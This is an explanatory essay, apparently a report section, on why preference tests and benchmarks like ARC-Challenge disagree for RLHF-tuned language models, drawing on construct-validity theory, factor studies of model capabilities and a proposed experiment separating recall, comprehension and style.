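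Yet RLHF lowered scores on several established tests, including HellaSwag, which is multiple choice, and the reading tests SQuAD and DROP. The researchers could avoid much of this loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training, which was to predict ordinary text, into the RLHF. People did not like the resulting answers any less, so the higher preference evidently did not require the lower scores.

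InstructGPT's preference gain reflected more than style. On TruthfulQA, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, and it made up information about half as often when working from a supplied text. It also followed users' instructions much better. A model that doesn't follow instructions will lose most preference tests regardless of its knowledge, but it may still do well on a benchmark that only compares the probabilities of listed options.

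Ouyang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, fine-tuning GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of existing language tests rewritten as instructions. The FLAN model won only 29.8% of comparisons with a baseline that had learned from written answers alone, and the T0 model won 26.8%, while InstructGPT won 73.4%. The mix of tasks was probably one reason, since almost half of the requests from OpenAI's customers asked the model to generate text, such as a story, and only 2.6% asked a question about a supplied text. Training for tests can therefore do little to improve a model's performance with users.

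The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives multiple-choice exam results before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, which OpenAI took as a sign that RLHF had not substantially changed the model's abilities. Some individual scores changed more, rising from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad exam and falling from 91.4% to 86.2% on the SAT's maths questions. Changes of this size could easily be due to chance. The chemistry percentages fit a 60-question exam with 31 correct answers before RLHF and 38 after.

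OpenAI did not publish a preference test between these two versions of GPT-4. *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023), a survey of ChatGPT research, cites a 70.2% preference for GPT-4 over GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, on 5,214 prompts. The exam results show that RLHF can leave multiple-choice scores nearly unchanged, but they don't show how much it improved the answers that people saw.

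*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer conflict. The researchers fine-tuned small open models on a large collection of ChatGPT's answers, most of which users had shared online. Crowdworkers compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal or better. That figure includes ties, so it is not a win rate, but the researchers were surprised that such small models did so well.

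The imitators did no better than the original models on any benchmark the researchers tried, including MMLU, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions without answer options, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and its use of lists, and crowdworkers without specialist knowledge could easily miss their mistakes.

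The models may have scored lower without forgetting any facts. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the chatty training data conflicted with the form of the tests. When they instead trained the original models on about 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, the scores rose to 22 and 27. Some of this gain may come from learning to give answers of the expected length.

Feuer and colleagues measured the effect of preference tuning more directly. They took three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each fine-tuned on a different set of instructions, and trained them further on pairs of better and worse answers.

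| Instruction data | Change on Arena-Hard-Auto | Change in world knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 |

In all three cases, as in the opening case, the judge model preferred the new answers and the average score on knowledge benchmarks fell. The size of the gain did not predict the size of the loss. The Magpie and UltraChat models' knowledge scores fell by the same amount, but the judge's preference for their answers rose by very different amounts. All three cases used the same method and preference data, so they are closer to one experiment than to three. None used process supervision, so ordinary preference tuning can also produce a model that wins more comparisons but answers fewer benchmark questions correctly.

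## Can recall, comprehension and style be measured separately?

Halawi and colleagues suggested that ARC-Challenge measures comprehension and recall, while their preference test measured writing quality. To check this, researchers would need separate scores for comprehension, recall and writing quality, but neither test provides them.

### What ARC-Challenge questions require

In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) labelled 192 ARC-Challenge questions by the knowledge and reasoning they require. At least three annotators labelled each question. The most common knowledge label was "basic facts", which covers questions such as which element makes up most of the air. It was the majority label for 69 questions, compared with 33 for causes and processes, 19 for experiments and 16 for definitions.

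None of these questions comes with a source text, so a model has to supply the facts from memory. ARC-Challenge therefore tests comprehension only in a limited sense. The model has to understand a short question and its options, and sometimes infer the answer from facts it remembers. Reading tests supply a passage. MCTest, for example, has questions about 660 fictional children's stories, so a model can't know the answers in advance unless it saw the test in training. SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, and a model may already know some of those answers.

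The annotators agreed fairly well about knowledge. They all gave the same main label to 64 of the 192 questions, and their agreement score was 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For reasoning, they all gave the same main label to only 27. The paper reports a score of −0.68 for reasoning, but this must be a mistake because the score can't fall below −0.5 with three or more annotators. The paper's counts of matching labels suggest a value somewhat above zero.

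The reasoning a question requires also depends on what the model remembers. For example, one ARC question is about how giant redwood trees change energy from one form to another. A model that remembers that trees change solar energy into chemical energy only has to match this fact to an option, while a model that remembers only that plants do this must also infer that trees do. The question tests mostly recall in the first model and partly reasoning in the second, so nobody can sort ARC questions into "recall" and "reasoning" in a way that holds for all models.

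### Asking with and without a passage

Researchers can begin to separate recall from comprehension by asking a model the same questions twice, once without a source and once with a passage that contains the necessary facts. The model's accuracy without the passage, called closed-book accuracy, estimates recall, and its improvement with the passage estimates comprehension.

Boratko and colleagues ran a similar test on DrQA, a reading program from 2017. DrQA answered 7 of 47 ARC questions correctly when an automatic search supplied the sentences, and 27 when people chose them. It could evidently use many of the facts once it had them. However, this was not a true closed-book comparison, because the automatic search often gave the program irrelevant text.

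A model that already knows most of the answers has little room to gain. One way to allow for this is to divide the gain by the share of questions that the model missed without the passage:

adjusted gain = (accuracy with passage − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose model A scores 80% without passages and 92% with them, while model B scores 60% and 84%. B gains 24 points and A only 12, but each model's adjusted gain is 60%. By this measure, they differ in recall and are equally good at using a passage.

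Neither score measures recall or comprehension alone. A model has to understand a question before it can recall the answer, and lucky guesses raise closed-book accuracy if the prompt lists options. A passage may help the model recall a fact it already had, or let it find the answer by matching words. The extra text in a long passage can also lead it to a wrong answer.

A further condition with an irrelevant passage of the same length would show how much extra text affects the score. Another could use a passage of invented facts, which would make recall useless. The passage could describe one imaginary mineral that dissolves in vinegar and another that doesn't, and the question could be how to tell them apart. As a related precaution, Bean and colleagues recommend testing background knowledge directly and adjusting the scores for it when a benchmark requires that knowledge but is meant to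 measure something else.

### What would justify the name "comprehension"?

Even with a careful passage test, researchers need more evidence before calling the score a measure of "comprehension." *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the kind of evidence they need when no single outcome defines the quality they want to measure.

They gave the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to use the test for predicting sweat, but not to say that it measures proneness to anxiety, because ambitious students might also sweat at the news. The claim becomes more convincing if the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and another anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which would probably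 correlate with a measure of ambition.

A score for comprehension would need similar support. It should correlate with other reading tests, including ones with invented facts, and less strongly with tests of obscure facts or ratings of tone. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests that should agree do not, the correlation can't show whether the fault lies in one test, the other test or the idea of the construct. So the low correlations between some benchmarks and preference tests don't establish which kind of test is at fault.

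### Separating the quality from the method

Every test combines a trait, the quality it is meant to measure, with a method, such as multiple choice or a judge's rating. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that scores reflect both, and that researchers need to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, to separate the two effects. The matrix in the title is a table of the correlations between all the tests.

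The matrix below uses invented numbers for an imaginary group of language models. It covers recall and comprehension, each measured by multiple choice and by a judge's grades for long answers. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities.

| | Recall, multiple choice | Comprehension, multiple choice | Recall, judged | Comprehension, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
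| Comprehension, multiple choice | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Recall, judged | 0.50 | 0.35 | (0.90) | |
| Comprehension, judged | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.75 | (0.90) |

The two recall tests, one multiple-choice and one based on long answers, correlate at 0.50. Tests that share neither trait nor method correlate at 0.35, so the recall tests have something specific in common. But recall and comprehension correlate at 0.75 when they are measured by the same method, so a model's multiple-choice recall score predicts its multiple-choice comprehension score better than it predicts its recall in long answers.

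If the effects of trait, method and chance on a score add up, and the two methods are unrelated, the matrix also shows how much each contributes. The two recall tests share only the trait, so the trait accounts for 50% of the variance in each score. Sharing a method raises the correlation between recall and comprehension from 0.35 to 0.75, so the method accounts for 40%. Chance accounts for the remaining 10%, which fits the reliability of 0.90.

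The earlier formula implies that two tests with a correlation of 0.50 rank a third of model pairs in opposite orders. These two recall tests would differ that often even though both are reliable and both partly measure recall.

In the opening case, ARC-Challenge scores and GPT-4's preferences measured different traits by different methods, so either difference, or both, could have caused the disagreement. A preference test on explanations of the school science covered by ARC-Challenge would change mainly the method.

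Campbell and Fiske found that real matrices were often worse than this invented one. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. People who rate someone highly on one quality tend to rate them highly on others, which psychologists call a halo effect. The judge models in Feuer and colleagues' study may have shown the same effect.

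Another of their matrices, from a 1936 study, bears more directly on recall and comprehension. People took tests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary, each with social and abstract content. The two comprehension tests correlated at 0.48, more than either did with tests that differed in both skill and content (0.29 to 0.40). The two memory tests correlated at only 0.31, about as much as they did with tests that differed in both. Comprehension was therefore partly separable, but the memory tests did not clearly measure one distinct ability. The memory tests also required people to learn new material, such as names and faces, whereas a language model recalls facts from training.

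In these terms, a judge's preference for a friendly tone is part of the method when a test measures science knowledge, but part of the trait when it measures how pleasant a chatbot is to use.

Researchers have applied Campbell and Fiske's criteria to language models, though mainly to measure personality. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) used them on models that imitate users with assigned personalities. In 99% of 360 checks, two measures of the same trait had a clearly positive correlation. Only 71% of the checks showed a correlation higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.

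### What do factor studies find?

Researchers use factor analysis to find a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why some scores rise and fall together across models. If recall and comprehension varied separately, scores on recall tests should depend on different factors from scores on comprehension tests.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) did not find separate factors for recall and comprehension in an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. Using results from 29 models on 27 tasks, they found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The comprehension factor strongly influenced scores for summarising news articles (a weight of 0.91) and answering questions about books and film scripts (0.86). But it influenced scores on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, almost as strongly (0.82), so "comprehension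 and recall" would have been at least as good a name for it.

The sample was small, and the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual statistical standards. The researchers also left out a useful comparison between Natural Questions with and without a passage. The benchmark collection had both versions, but they kept only the one with a passage, to limit the number of quantities they had to estimate.

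A larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), began by treating knowledge as separate from reading and writing. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that division did not fit the results from 591 models. The study ended up with one factor that combined knowledge with reading and writing, and a general factor that influenced every test.

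*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analysed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard. A standard analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variation and tended to be higher in larger models. According to the thesis, this apparent general ability is mostly a proxy for model size. Its preferred analysis, which includes size and assumes that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises, found three main factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%.

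However, an analysis with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve rather than size seems to have split the dominant factor. All 19 tasks were also multiple choice, scored by which letter the model gave the highest probability, so the study can't separate ability from skill at answering in that format.

The number of factors also depends on the tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten common benchmarks. In *CogBattery* (2026), which gave 54 models tasks from human psychology, the largest component explained only 39%. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the results of more than 4,000 models and chose the one with a general factor plus a separate factor for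 each benchmark. Under all six, some questions were more closely related than the structure could explain. A factor specific to one benchmark could reflect its subject, its format or both.

Recall and comprehension may be different abilities even if they rise together across models, because developers usually improve both at once by training larger models on more text. Two models of the same size could still differ in only one of them. In Cheng and colleagues' results, Grok 4 and Claude 4.5 Opus each led on a different kind of factual test, which suggests that such differences occur. Factor studies of many unrelated models are therefore weak evidence of what process supervision does to one model.

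### How often do benchmark designers check?

Most benchmark papers leave out at least some of the evidence that Cronbach and Meehl asked for. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers and found that 78.2% defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned qualities whose meaning is disputed or unclear. Only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others for similar qualities, and few used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

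About 61% of the papers defined the quality they measured as a combination of several parts, which Bean and colleagues recommend measuring separately. Their example is GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The GSM8K paper attributes the problems' difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Rating how much of each skill a problem requires would make a low score easier to interpret.

These percentages are approximate, because usually only one person reviewed each paper in full. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.52. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024. Psychology has similar problems. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

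### An experiment for the process-supervision case

A single experiment could test most of the explanations for the opening case. Researchers would train some copies of one model on finished outputs alone and others on the same outputs with the intermediate steps, repeating each method with several seeds. If runs of the same method had a standard deviation of 1 point on ARC-Challenge, five runs of each method would give the gap between them a standard error of about 0.6 points, small enough to detect a 3.5-point gap. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, and detecting that gap would take many more runs.

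Every model would then answer the roughly 800 ARC-Challenge questions that make sense without options. It would answer each one with and without options, and with and without a passage containing the relevant facts. A program would score the multiple-choice responses, and people would read a sample of them to check the program. Answer matching would grade the answers written without options. A smaller set of passages about invented facts would test comprehension with little help from recall.

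The models would also write long answers to about 500 prompts asking them to explain the same science, such as why a bicycle slows down sooner on gravel. Judges would compare the original answers, then compare versions that a third model had rewritten in one style and at similar lengths. If rewriting changed the verdict on 40% of the prompts, 500 prompts would give about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the win rate from 58% to 50%.

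Two science teachers would independently mark false claims and bad steps in about 200 original answers from each method, without knowing which method had produced them or which answers the judges had preferred. Uesato and colleagues detected the difference in trace error with a sample of that size. The teachers would also check whether the rewriting had changed any claims.

| Result | Explanation it would support |
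|---|---|
| Runs of one method differ from each other as much as the two methods do | Chance |
| The benchmark gap disappears when people read the models' choices | Errors in multiple-choice scoring |
| Process-supervised models trail with options and lead without them | Picking an answer differs from writing one |
| Their win rate falls to about 50% after rewriting, and the teachers find no difference in errors | Style or length |
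| Their win rate stays near 58% after rewriting, and the teachers find fewer bad steps | Sounder reasoning |
| They trail without a passage but not with one | Weaker recall |
| They trail on passages about invented facts | Weaker comprehension |

Several of these results could occur together. If Halawi and colleagues are right, the process-supervised models would lose their preference advantage after rewriting and have no advantage on the science questions, with or without options or a passage. If the models kept their win rate after rewriting, or gave more correct answers without options, writing quality could not be the whole explanation.
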